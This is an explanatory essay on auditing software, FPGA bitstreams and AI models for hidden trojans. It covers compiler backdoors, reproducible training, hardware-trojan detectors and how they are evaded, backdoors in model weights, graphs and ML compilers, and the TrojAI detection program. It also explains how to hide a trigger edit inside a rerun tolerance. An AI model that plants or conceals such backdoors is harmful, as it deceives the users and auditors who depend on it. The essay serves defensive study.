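The first change makes the compiler add a secret password to the binary whenever it recognizes the source of the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will see this change, even though the login program's source contains nothing wrong.

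The second change therefore makes the compiler detect when it is compiling its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes the changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler is then clean, but every compiler descended from the infected binary still carries the trojan.

A reproducible build offers no protection. Two people who compile the clean source with the infected compiler will get the same infected binary, down to the last bit. The same would be true of a match in Banbury if one of the compilers that Huawei supplied had contained such a trojan, since it would have affected both copies equally. (Nothing in the board's reports suggests that one did.)

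David A. Wheeler worked out a good answer in the 2000s, which he called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. Call the suspect compiler's binary A and its published source s, and suppose that A is supposed to be what comes out when this compiler compiles its own source. Let T be the second compiler, and write T(s) for the binary that T makes from s. The checker computes

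X = T(s)

Y = X(s)

and compares Y with A.

X and A will have different bits even if nobody has tampered with A, because T and the compiler that built A generate different machine code. But X and an untampered A come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce identical files when they compile s. Y, the file X produces from s, should therefore match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's trojan, X and Y won't contain it, so Y won't match A.

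T can be slow, old or flawed, as long as it does not contain the same trojan. An attacker in 1984 would have had trouble infecting a compiler that someone else wrote later. Wheeler used the method on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. The method requires s to compile deterministically, and a match proves only that A corresponds to s. If the published source contains the trojan, Y and A will both contain it and still match.

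Training also has a toolchain, made up of a machine-learning framework, numerical libraries and the software that drives the GPUs. A compromised framework could in principle recognize a particular training job and alter the weights, while the published training code looked clean. Wheeler's method does not carry over directly. It works because a compiler can compile itself, and this second step removes the stylistic differences between T and A. A language model does not produce copies of itself from its training data, so the auditor would have only the first step, where the bits would differ even if neither framework were compromised. The method could still work if the training procedure specified every calculation so exactly that two independent frameworks had to produce the same weights.

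### What Debian counts as source

HCSEC knew what to ask Huawei for, but people disagree about what counts as a model's source. Debian has had the most practical version of that argument because its rules require it to decide. Only software that meets its guidelines can enter the main section of its archive, and those guidelines require source code.

These rules were already hard to apply to firmware. Many laptops cannot use their Wi-Fi without a firmware blob from the manufacturer, and Debian's official installer used to leave such blobs out because nobody outside the manufacturer has the source. In 2022 Debian's developers voted to ship them with the installer. Debian still classes them as non-free and keeps them in a separate section, so users can see which parts of their system nobody at Debian can inspect.

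In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed that Debian keep AI models out of its main section if they have a free license but come "without original training data or program". Such models would not meet the guidelines, according to the text on Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) page. The proposal left open whether the non-free section could take them. Eight other developers formally backed it. Zhou added that publishing a useful model under a permissive license was generous, given the cost of training, and that not everybody would like the outcome.

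A counter-proposal would have gone further by requiring that others be able to repeat the training. Supporters of releasing the data argued that it makes tampering discoverable. jzb's example is a speech-to-text model that refuses certain words. A person could find and understand the recordings with missing words in its training data, but in the weights the refusal is a slight shift in a huge number of values.

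Others disagreed, arguing that weights already count as source under the usual free-software test because they are what people modify, and that the training data is therefore optional.

The reply is fair about changing a model, but it does not help anyone find out what a model contains. The table separates these uses.

| What the developer releases | Run and fine-tune | Search the data for planted examples | Confirm that this data produced these weights |
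|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Yes | No | No |
| Weights, training program and data | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with repeatable training | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the cost of a training run |

Zhou's rule corresponds to the second row and the counter-proposal to the third. HCSEC encountered the gap between them in 2011. A developer could publish a clean dataset along with weights trained on a slightly different one, and no reader of the dataset would know.

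Searching the data is also hard. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need around 86,000 years to read them all, so an auditor needs software and some idea of what to search for. The third row is out of reach for volunteers. Meta reports that training the 8-billion-weight version took 1.46 million GPU-hours, or 167 years on a single GPU of the same type.

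Zhou withdrew the proposal before it came to a vote, so Debian still has a settled policy on opaque firmware but not on opaque models.

### Why two training runs differ

Even if the money is available and the developer hands over everything, the auditor may not get the same weights. The first obstacle is the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. These are easy to reproduce because a computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, which the developer can publish.

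Rounding is harder. GPUs often calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits and round off the rest. Past 16,777,216, this format can no longer represent every whole number, and as a result

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the computer rounds away each 1 when it is added. In the second, the 2 is large enough not to be rounded away. The order of addition therefore affects the answer, and a GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that can depend on which finishes first. A different GPU model, a new version of the numerical library or a larger cluster may also split the work differently.

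The discrepancies are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If a neuron's sum is just above zero in one run and just below zero in the other, the neuron is active in only one of them, and the next update differs by more than a rounding error. After enough steps, the two sets of weights can be far apart even though the models perform about equally well.

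On a single machine, frameworks can usually avoid the problem by using slower procedures that add in a fixed order. HCSEC's difficulties with unstable tools and unrecorded settings were similar, and they also had known remedies that took effort. These procedures are not enough when two parties use different hardware.

### Checking a run in pieces

One approach allows for small differences between training runs. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint and records which training examples it used between checkpoints. The auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the later one. Jia and colleagues mainly wanted developers to be able to prove that a model was theirs and not stolen.

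The trouble is the tolerance. Suppose honest reruns of an 8-billion-weight model typically disagree by 0.001 per weight. Adding up the squares of the differences and taking the root gives a total distance of

0.001 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 89

and the auditor has to allow at least that much. Now an attacker picks a neuron with 4,096 inputs and changes each of its weights by 0.006. The model moves by only 0.006 × √4,096 ≈ 0.38. But if each change has the sign that matches the trigger, and the inputs are around 1 in size, the neuron's sum rises by 0.006 × 4,096 ≈ 25 whenever the trigger appears. On other inputs the changes mostly cancel. Limiting the change to any single weight would hardly help, since among 8 billion honest differences some will also be as large as 0.006.

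In 2023 a group that included several of the inventors also found more general ways to forge a convincing record, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. They concluded that a provably sound version would need a better theory of how training works.

Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed the same year, checks the data more directly. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. An auditor with the checkpoints can measure this bump and notice if the developer has left data out of its account or claimed data that the model never saw. The developer must also commit to the random seed in advance, so that it cannot try many seeds and keep a convenient one (tampered random numbers can carry a backdoor by themselves). Because the bump is a statistical signal, a few hundred secret examples among billions would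 probably go undetected.

Since 2024, researchers have made progress on getting identical bits from training on different GPUs. In a method by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, the developer calculates in higher precision than the final weights need and rounds the intermediate results. Two GPUs whose results differ only in the last few digits will then usually round to the same number. They can still round differently near a boundary: to two decimal places, 0.12499 becomes 0.12 and 0.12501 becomes 0.13. In those cases the developer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log.

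This method reproduced training exactly on three different NVIDIA GPUs. If the auditor's final hash differs from the developer's, the two can compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the hashes first diverge, and so on. For a run of a million steps, about twenty comparisons identify the first disputed step, and a referee needs to repeat only that one. Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, also settles disputes by narrowing them down, and uses a library that fixes the order of additions so that different machines get the same results. Its guarantee holds as long as at least one of the firms doing the training is honest.

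The largest model in the 2024 experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, about a seventieth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The bigger obstacle is that the auditor has to repeat the entire training run. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would cost about $2.9 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, which a government could pay to check a model for its hospitals. Repeating 1% of the run would cost $29,000, but the auditor would have only a 1% chance of checking any particular step that the developer had falsified.

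Cryptographic proofs, like those for single answers, let the auditor check a training run without repeating it, but the developer must do the extra computation to produce the proof. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves that each step of training was done correctly. For an image model with 10 million weights and only 16 examples per step, the prover needs about 15 minutes a step. At that rate, proving a modest run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Checking the finished proof takes 130 milliseconds, however long the training was.

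### Weights that nobody trained

Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin gave a strong reason for such checks in 2022. Most research on backdoors had assumed that the attacker poisons the training data. Hong and his colleagues instead edited the weights of a finished model by hand. They found neurons that the model could do without, adjusted the weights so that these neurons responded strongly to the trigger and little to other inputs, and then strengthened the connections from these neurons to the wrong answer. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time across four image datasets and four kinds of network, and it evaded many defenses designed against poisoning.

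Hong and his colleagues argue that models need proofs of origin for the same reason that compiled programs do. An attacker can hide changes in a compiled program, and security engineers do not expect to find every malicious change by studying the binary, so they ask for evidence of where it came from.

The argument seems right for the attack it addresses. If somebody edited the weights after training, an exact rerun from the same data and code will produce different weights, however well the attacker hid the edit. The auditor does not need to know the trigger, or even what a backdoor is. A rerun that tolerates small differences is much less safe, because a skilled attacker would make a small edit like the single-neuron change above.

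An exact rerun of training also reproduces any backdoor that came from the data, so auditors rerunning it on different machines would all report a match. The match would show that the dataset contains whatever made the model misbehave, which is useful to someone who can search the dataset, but it would give the auditors no reason to start searching.

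## Searching a circuit for hidden logic

A buyer with no clean copy to compare against and no source code to rebuild from can still search the file itself. For an FPGA, this means translating the bitstream back into a netlist and looking for logic that doesn't seem to belong. Vendors generally don't publish what each configuration bit does, so outsiders had to work that out first.

### From bits to gates

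Project IceStorm documents the bitstreams of the iCE40, a family of small FPGAs from Lattice. Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser picked the family for its simple, regular layout and released their first tools in March 2015. They are "pretty confident" that their documentation of two sizes of the chip is complete. As far as they can tell, their software converts any bitstream that Lattice's tools produce into working Verilog for the two chips they worked on most.

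Project X-Ray documents Xilinx's 7-series, the chip family with the Starbleed flaw. It is meant to help people build free design tools, but the results also help anyone inspecting a bitstream. *bit2fasm*, a guide from Brigham Young University, describes a program in the project that converts a bitstream into FASM, a text format that lists which of the chip's features the file switches on.

The SymbiFlow toolchain uses the project's information, which comes from scripts called fuzzers. A fuzzer has the vendor's software build many small designs with different settings, then looks for bits that change along with each setting. If a setting is on in a random half of 50 designs, an unrelated bit that varied at random would have a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of matching it in all 50. Even in the family's largest bitstream, which has 447 million bits, the chance that at least one unrelated bit would match is only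 about one in 2.5 million. Real bits don't vary independently, so the work is messier in practice. Kataria and colleagues used a small version of the method to find the bits that control the pins in Cisco's routers.

The method works because a given bit has the same function in every design for that chip. A weight has no fixed function across models, so someone who compared two models' files would learn little about the next model.

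### What the netlist leaves out

IceStorm's documentation follows one tiny design all the way around. The source is a module called "top" with inputs a and b and an output y, defined as

y = a & b

The tools put this AND gate in a lookup table in column 1, row 11 of the chip, with the contents 0001000000000000. Going back from the bitstream to Verilog gives

y = b ? a : 0

which means "a if b is 1, otherwise 0". This is still an AND gate, although nobody wrote it that way. The module is now called "chip". The names a, b and y are back only because the person running the tool also supplied the designer's list of which signal uses which pin. Everything else has a label that describes its position on the chip.

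Losing the signal names doesn't matter in a design with three signals, but in a processor with 100,000 gates the analyst also loses the division into modules, so nothing marks where the memory controller ends and the encryption unit begins. The netlist also doesn't record what each part is for, so a wire that turns on when a counter reaches 10,000 might be a timeout or a trojan's trigger. The designer's source code could label the wire "timeout", but an attacker could write the same label. In Huawei's code, a misleading name concealed an unsafe function.

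*Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) argues that a single AND gate can't be meaningfully classified as benign or malicious without any context. A detector therefore needs a definition of "suspicious" that doesn't depend on knowing what the designer wanted.

### Logic that the tests never use

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) describes a method called unused circuit identification (UCI), which flags logic as suspicious if it had no effect in any test. The method relies on the fact that a trojan has to stay hidden while the design team tests the circuit.

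A circuit might grant access when d₁ (the user has permission) and d₂ (the user has asked) are both 1, so its normal output is n = d₁ AND d₂. An attacker adds two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂. When both are 1, the final output f equals d₂, so anyone who asks gets in. Otherwise, f equals n. If t₁ and t₂ are never both 1 during testing, f equals n in every test. UCI records all pairs of connected wires that carried the same value throughout testing and flags the logic between them, because a plain wire would have given the same test results.

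BlueChip, a system by Hicks and colleagues, then removes the flagged hardware and uses software to carry out any instruction that needed it. A false alarm should therefore slow the processor without breaking it.

A year later Sturton and colleagues, including two of UCI's inventors, showed how to evade it. Their program built small circuits by brute force, aiming to cover everything with up to three gates, and found 2,317 that gave correct results in normal use, misbehaved when triggered, and escaped UCI. Roughly speaking, these circuits calculate the normal result indirectly, so that the equivalent of n never appears on a wire of its own. Every pair of connected wires differs in at least one harmless test, so UCI flags nothing.

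The researchers built one of these circuits into Leon3, an open-source processor. Any program that ran a secret sequence of instructions could take full control of the machine. The change added 12 lines of code overall, and the processor still passed the official certification tests for its type. UCI did not flag the trojan, but only because the researchers had added one use of the trigger instruction to the tests. The standard tests never used that instruction, so UCI would otherwise have flagged the two signals that watched for it. An attacker in their scenario could not have changed the tests. They argue that an attacker would instead choose an instruction that the tests already contain, which seems right, since the attacker is allowed to know the tests.

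Sturton and colleagues also found that UCI flags less logic as testing increases, because each additional test can only reveal that two wires sometimes differ, which clears that pair. More thorough testing therefore makes the attacker's job easier. They tried several natural repairs, such as also flagging logic that a single gate could replace, and for each one found a circuit that evaded it. They think the hard part is deciding which class of malicious circuits a detector should catch, before designing any algorithm.

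### Inputs that almost never matter

FANCI, which Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan introduced in 2013, doesn't use tests at all. It calculates how often each input to a piece of logic affects the output, a quantity called the control value:

CV = (patterns in which flipping this input changes the output) ÷ (all input patterns)

Each input of an ordinary two-input AND gate has a control value of 1/2. Now take a trigger made of an AND gate with 32 inputs. Flipping one input changes the output only if the other 31 are all 1. Two of the 2³² possible patterns meet this condition, one with the chosen input at 0 and one with it at 1, so

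CV = 2 ÷ 2³² = 2⁻³¹

or about one in 2.1 billion. FANCI combines the control values of a wire's inputs into one score, such as their mean or median, and flags the wire if the score is below a threshold. Its inventors suggested 0.001.

The choice of score matters. The table applies both to the output f of the access circuit, with triggers of different widths.

| Trigger width | CV of each trigger input | Mean over all inputs | Median over all inputs |
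|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 32 bits | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.029 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With a 32-bit trigger, the median is far below the threshold, but the two legitimate inputs keep the mean well above it. FANCI would still catch this trojan with either score, because it also checks the output wire of the trigger's AND gate, where every input has a control value of 2⁻³¹.

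Harmless logic can score just as low. A circuit that tests whether a 32-bit number is zero has a control value of 2⁻³¹ for every input, and processors routinely test for zero. A person therefore has to examine each flagged wire and decide whether it is part of a trojan.

*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) showed how a trojan can evade FANCI. FANCI examines the logic between one clock tick and the next, so a trojan can spread its comparison over several ticks and check only a few trigger bits in each. Each input to a four-input AND gate has a control value of 2⁻³ = 0.125, which is too high to look suspicious. Zhang, Yuan and Xu put such trojans into five circuits and measured scores of around 0.1, a hundred times the suggested threshold.

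Raising the threshold just enough for FANCI to catch the trojans also made it flag 31% to 44% of the harmless wires. The worst case was OpenRISC, an open-source processor with 143,172 gates, 184 of which belonged to the trojan. An engineer would have had to check nearly half of the design by hand.

The same researchers had helped to develop a third detector, VeriTrust, which flags inputs that are unnecessary when untested cases are ignored. DeTrust defeats it too, by mixing the trigger with the circuit's normal logic so that every input has an ordinary function. The researchers rebuilt ten trojans from earlier work in this style, and after 12 test programs, ordinary testing, UCI and VeriTrust had detected none of them.

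Following signals across several clock ticks would in principle expose the full trigger again, but the analyst doesn't know how many ticks to follow, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ticks. Legitimate inputs also rarely affect the output over several ticks, which makes them hard to tell apart from trigger inputs. FANCI estimates control values from a sample of input patterns, 32,768 in the DeTrust experiments, so a legitimate input with a control value of 2⁻²⁰ and a trigger input with one of 2⁻⁶³ would both usually score zero.

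Zhang and colleagues suggest a narrower search. Engineers first decide which parts of the chip matter most, such as the encryption module, then trace which logic can affect those parts, and run the compute-intensive analysis only there. They said that how to choose those parts well was still an open question.

### Scanners in the cloud

Cloud companies that rent out FPGAs have a narrower problem, and have had better results. Customers load their own circuits, some of which can crash the chip. The best known is the ring oscillator, which in its simplest form is an inverter whose output feeds back into its own input, so it switches between 0 and 1 as fast as the hardware allows. Thousands of these switching together can draw enough current to make the supply voltage drop, which causes errors in neighboring circuits or shuts the chip down.

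In 2020, Tuan La, Dirk Koch and colleagues at the University of Manchester built FPGADefender, a scanner that looks for oscillators in a bitstream before the chip loads it. They found that oscillators using about 3% of a small board's logic could draw as much power as the board could supply. The simplest check ignores the flip-flops and follows the wires from gate to gate. If a path returns to its starting point, the circuit contains a loop that no clock controls. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of wires, and the check needs no test inputs.

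Finding such a loop is much easier than finding a trojan, because the harm comes from a known physical structure. The loop is visible even if the attacker plans to switch it on later. Ordinary designs rarely need one, so a provider can refuse every design that contains one, and a false alarm only means that an honest customer has to do some redesign.

Even so, harmful circuits can get past these checks. Amazon's FPGA service rejected designs with loops of this kind, but in 2019 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues described oscillators whose loops pass through a storage element, which a simple loop check misses. In 2021 La, Koch and colleagues crashed Amazon's machines with circuits that passed all of its checks, then extended their scanner to recognize them. Like antivirus software, the scanner needs someone to add each new structure to its list. It also does not detect a circuit that leaks its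 own user's data, since leaking a key can look like any other output.

### Extra branches in a model's graph

The computation graph is the one part of a model that people can read like a netlist. It lists the operations that the model performs and the order in which data passes through them, and some file formats store it alongside the weights. The graph might have a few thousand operations, while the weights contain billions of numbers. Each operation has a plain meaning, such as "multiply these matrices" or "add these two lists".

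Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed in *ShadowLogic* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's computational graph without changing any weight. They added branches that replace the model's answer when the input contains a trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger was a red square. The altered model labeled all 11 test pictures with the square as a tench, a kind of fish, and labeled the same pictures correctly without it. A second model failed to detect a person whenever a cup was also in view. The small language model Phi-3 produced a fixed sentence when the prompt contained a secret phrase.

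The article claims that these backdoors survive fine-tuning. This is plausible because fine-tuning changes the weights and normally leaves the graph unchanged, but the article reports no test. Its warnings about detection are less convincing, because its own diagrams, some made with ordinary graph viewers, plainly show the extra branches. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks with the same structure, so a program that compares the blocks would flag a branch that appears only at the end of the model or that checks the input against a stored list of words.

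A buyer can also avoid the search if the model uses a well-known architecture, because the published code that defines it is a golden reference for the graph. The buyer can discard the graph that came with the file, build a new one from trusted code, and load only the weights into it. The new graph won't contain the trojan's branches. This doesn't work for a model whose architecture only the seller knows.

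An attacker who controls the compiler can insert the branches later. A machine-learning compiler turns a model's graph into fast machine code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered a compiler to add a trigger detector during this step. The backdoor worked every time, had no effect on clean inputs, and left no trace in the training data, the weights or the original graph. The trigger was a pattern of repetition in the input, such as the spacing between uses of the word "and".

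In a 2024 poster about the work, Clifford and colleagues note that the change to the graph is simple but becomes very hard to find once the compiler has optimized the graph and produced machine code. They advise people with safety-critical systems to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. They also consider adding noise to every input, which destroys the trigger but reduces accuracy. Another option they consider is running the model with and without noise and comparing the answers, which takes longer.

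They overstate slightly when they claim that even a defender who knew the style of trigger could not search for it. This is true of their image trigger, which has 300 bits of entropy, or about 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. But their text trigger has only 22 bits, or about 4.2 million patterns. At a thousand texts a second, a tester who knew the style and could recognize the wrong answer could try them all in about 70 minutes, though a tester who didn't know the style would have no list of patterns to try.

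### Weights have no spare parts

An attacker who puts a trigger into a model's weights leaves its published computation graph unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, such a backdoor changes values in the weight matrices but not their sizes or connections, so searching for an added component won't find it.

UCI's idea applies to model weights, since an auditor can run a model on ordinary text and list the neurons that never activate. But models with no hidden logic have many such neurons too. Elena Voita, Javier Ferrando and Christoforos Nalmpantis reported in 2023 that in some layers of OPT-66B, a language model from Meta, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. In many newer models the activation function's output is almost never exactly zero, so the auditor would also have to choose a cut-off for "unused", with the same trade-off as in FANCI.

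The auditor could remove the quiet neurons without knowing what they do, much as BlueChip removes suspicious hardware. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg tried this on backdoored image and speech models in 2018, and found that an attacker can respond by training the model to use the same neurons for the backdoor and its normal task. DeTrust defeats VeriTrust similarly. The three researchers had better results when they fine-tuned the models on clean data after removing the neurons.

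FANCI's measure is harder to apply to model weights. Flipping an input bit in a circuit either changes the output or doesn't, but nearly every input to a neuron changes its sum a little, so the auditor would need to decide how large a change counts. A backdoor triggered by an unusual combination of ordinary inputs could also leave each input's influence looking normal.

### Tracing circuits in language models

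Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic presented in March 2025, is the closest thing to netlist recovery for weights. Individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, as Olah pointed out, so the researchers first train a replacement for part of the model. The replacement consists of features, units trained so that only a few are active at a time and each tends to stand for one recognizable idea. People, or another model, label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

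For a given prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the answer. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is how active s is on this prompt and w is the weight that connects it to t. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for capitals lead to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An experiment like this is good evidence that the features do what their labels suggest, at least for that prompt.

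Attribution graphs, which trace how a language model produces an output, cover much less of the model than hardware searches cover of a chip. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs rely on a replacement model built from more interpretable features. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement, run by itself, chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. The graphs account for the difference with error terms, which represent whatever the features failed to reproduce and which nobody can label. They also omit how the model computes its attention to earlier words. Reading the graph for a prompt of only tens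 of words could take a few hours.

| | Netlist recovered from a bitstream | Circuit traced in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | All of them | One prompt at a time |
| Accuracy | Exact, if the map of the bits is right | Approximate, with unexplained error terms |
| Labels | Positions on the chip | Ideas, inferred from example texts |
| Logic that is dormant | Listed with the rest | Missing |

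An analyst with a netlist knows exactly what each gate does but has to guess its purpose, while an analyst with a circuit traced in a neural network starts with a guess at each part's purpose but doesn't know exactly what it does.

The last row of the table matters most for backdoors. It follows from the formula, because a feature that is inactive on a prompt has a = 0, so all its arrows have zero strength and it does not appear in the graph. Tracing a thousand ordinary prompts would therefore probably not reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. If someone finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave, tracing could help explain why, and perhaps which part of the prompt was responsible.

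The connecting weights w exist whether or not a feature is active, so researchers can in principle read them for all prompts at once, as they would read a netlist. Anthropic's researchers found that many of these connections are interference, with large weights that rarely matter because the two features are seldom active together. A backdoor's connections would also have large weights and rarely matter, so they would be hard to tell from interference. FANCI has the same problem with the zero test.

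Another option is to train a model that is easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models in which they forced nearly all the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the most extreme case. Each neuron then has only a few connections, as a gate does. For simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could isolate the few parts responsible and check that the model needed them. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar quality. But the sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same ability, and a buyer who already has an ordinary model can't make it sparse by inspecting it.

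## Searching trained models for trojans

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined what could go wrong when a company pays someone else to train its neural network. Garg also works on chip security, and a year earlier he co-wrote *Verifiable ASICs*, which proposed using a trusted chip to check one made by an untrusted foundry. A company that outsources training is in much the same position as the foundry's customer, except that it has no design file.

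A model can pass a buyer's tests on examples the trainer has never seen and still contain a backdoor. "BadNets: Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain" demonstrated this on a classifier of handwritten digits and then on one that reads US street signs. For the street sign classifier, the researchers added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labeled them as speed limit signs. The trained model read ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

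They then retrained the model to read Swedish signs, as a company might do with a downloaded model. The new training data had no stickers, but the backdoor survived, and the trigger lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 25% on average. The attacker could no longer count on a particular wrong answer but could still use the trigger to cause errors.

### A test with hidden answers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program to find backdoors in finished models, in February 2019. The program assumed that the buyer has the model but does not have the training data or any control over training. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what the research teams and testers learned.

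The testers, led by NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and divided them into rounds by task. In each round they published some models with labels showing which had trojans, so that teams could build detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector to NIST in a container. NIST ran it on the secret models without a network connection and returned a score, so the teams could not study the test models by hand. Teams could submit about every twelve hours and could have tuned their detectors to the secret models by trial and error. The testers held back a third set of models to check for this.

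The program first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being trojaned gets a penalty of −ln(0.1) = 2.3, and one that gives it 99% gets 4.6. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 per model. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5.

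It was also hard to produce clean models for a fair comparison, because a badly trained model that keeps misreading one sign behaves much like a trojaned one. The testers therefore required high accuracy and tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an untampered model. Nobody screens the models on a public hub this way, so the same detectors would probably raise more false alarms there.

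### Classifying the weights

Weight analysis starts with a collection of models already known to be clean or poisoned. For each layer, researchers calculate statistics such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread and the largest singular values. They then train an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from poisoned ones. To check a new model, they calculate the same statistics and run the classifier on them. This often takes seconds and doesn't require running the model or understanding its inputs.

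A simple case shows why a backdoor might leave a trace. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a sticker turns any picture into "speed limit", the speed-limit row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and positive weights accumulate there. A team at the University of California San Diego adds up each row and looks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme number and its neighbor by the full range. If five rows add up to 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 5.1, then

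Q = (5.1 − 3.3) ÷ (5.1 − 3.0) = 0.86

The usual threshold for five numbers is 0.71 at 95% confidence, so the last row looks suspicious.

Neurons in models trained from scratch have no fixed order, so one team sorted the values in each weight matrix before classifying the models. Sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign models. But it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for some street-sign models in a TrojAI round, so whether sorting helps depends on how the models were made.

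### Working backward to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave. For an image classifier, the researcher picks a target answer, such as "speed limit", and takes some clean pictures of other signs. A patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the picture the pattern covers:

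x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the picture with the patch. The search starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly changes m and p to reduce

(error in getting the target answer) + λ × (sum of m)

The first term favors patches that change the answer, the second favors small ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Calculus gives the direction in which to change every pixel, so the search is far quicker than trying patches at random. The researcher repeats it for each of the other possible answers. Almost any model will give a chosen answer if the patch covers most of the picture. But if a tiny patch works for one answer and all the others need large ones, the model probably contains a trojan.

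Some trojans affect only one kind of input, so the researcher has to search every pair of true and target answers. A model with 120 answers has 14,280 pairs. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, mostly searches the answers whose patches are shrinking fastest but occasionally tries the others. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. In a round with object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team met the limit by first selecting a few likely pairs.

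Text needs a different search, because a pixel can change slightly but no word is halfway between "cat" and "dog". The Purdue team's solution is to represent the unknown trigger word as a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. The share of word i is proportional to

exp(sᵢ ÷ T)

where sᵢ is a score that the search adjusts and T is a setting called the temperature. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.2 gives them 99.3% and 0.7%. A low temperature produces a real word but makes the search get stuck easily, so the method starts high and cools gradually.

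For large language models, the same team found it easier to look for the response than for the trigger. Suppose a trojaned model replies "Michael! He is the best!" to any prompt containing a secret phrase. Their scanner, BAIT, adds the word "Michael" after many unrelated prompts that don't contain the phrase. A clean model continues in many different ways, while the trojaned one tends to complete the slogan whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary this way and flags the model if any of them leads to the same nearly certain continuation across prompts. In the team's tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for a trigger and response together.

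### Where each method failed

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach.

| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 0.97 (2023) | 0.92 (2021) |
| Agents crossing a grid with lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
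| Malware detectors for Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

The trojaned agents headed into the lava after seeing a cross of five lava squares. A detector that doesn't reconstruct the trigger got a perfect score for finding them. It measures how each part of the view influences the agent's choices. Lava counts heavily against a move for a clean agent but not for a trojaned one.

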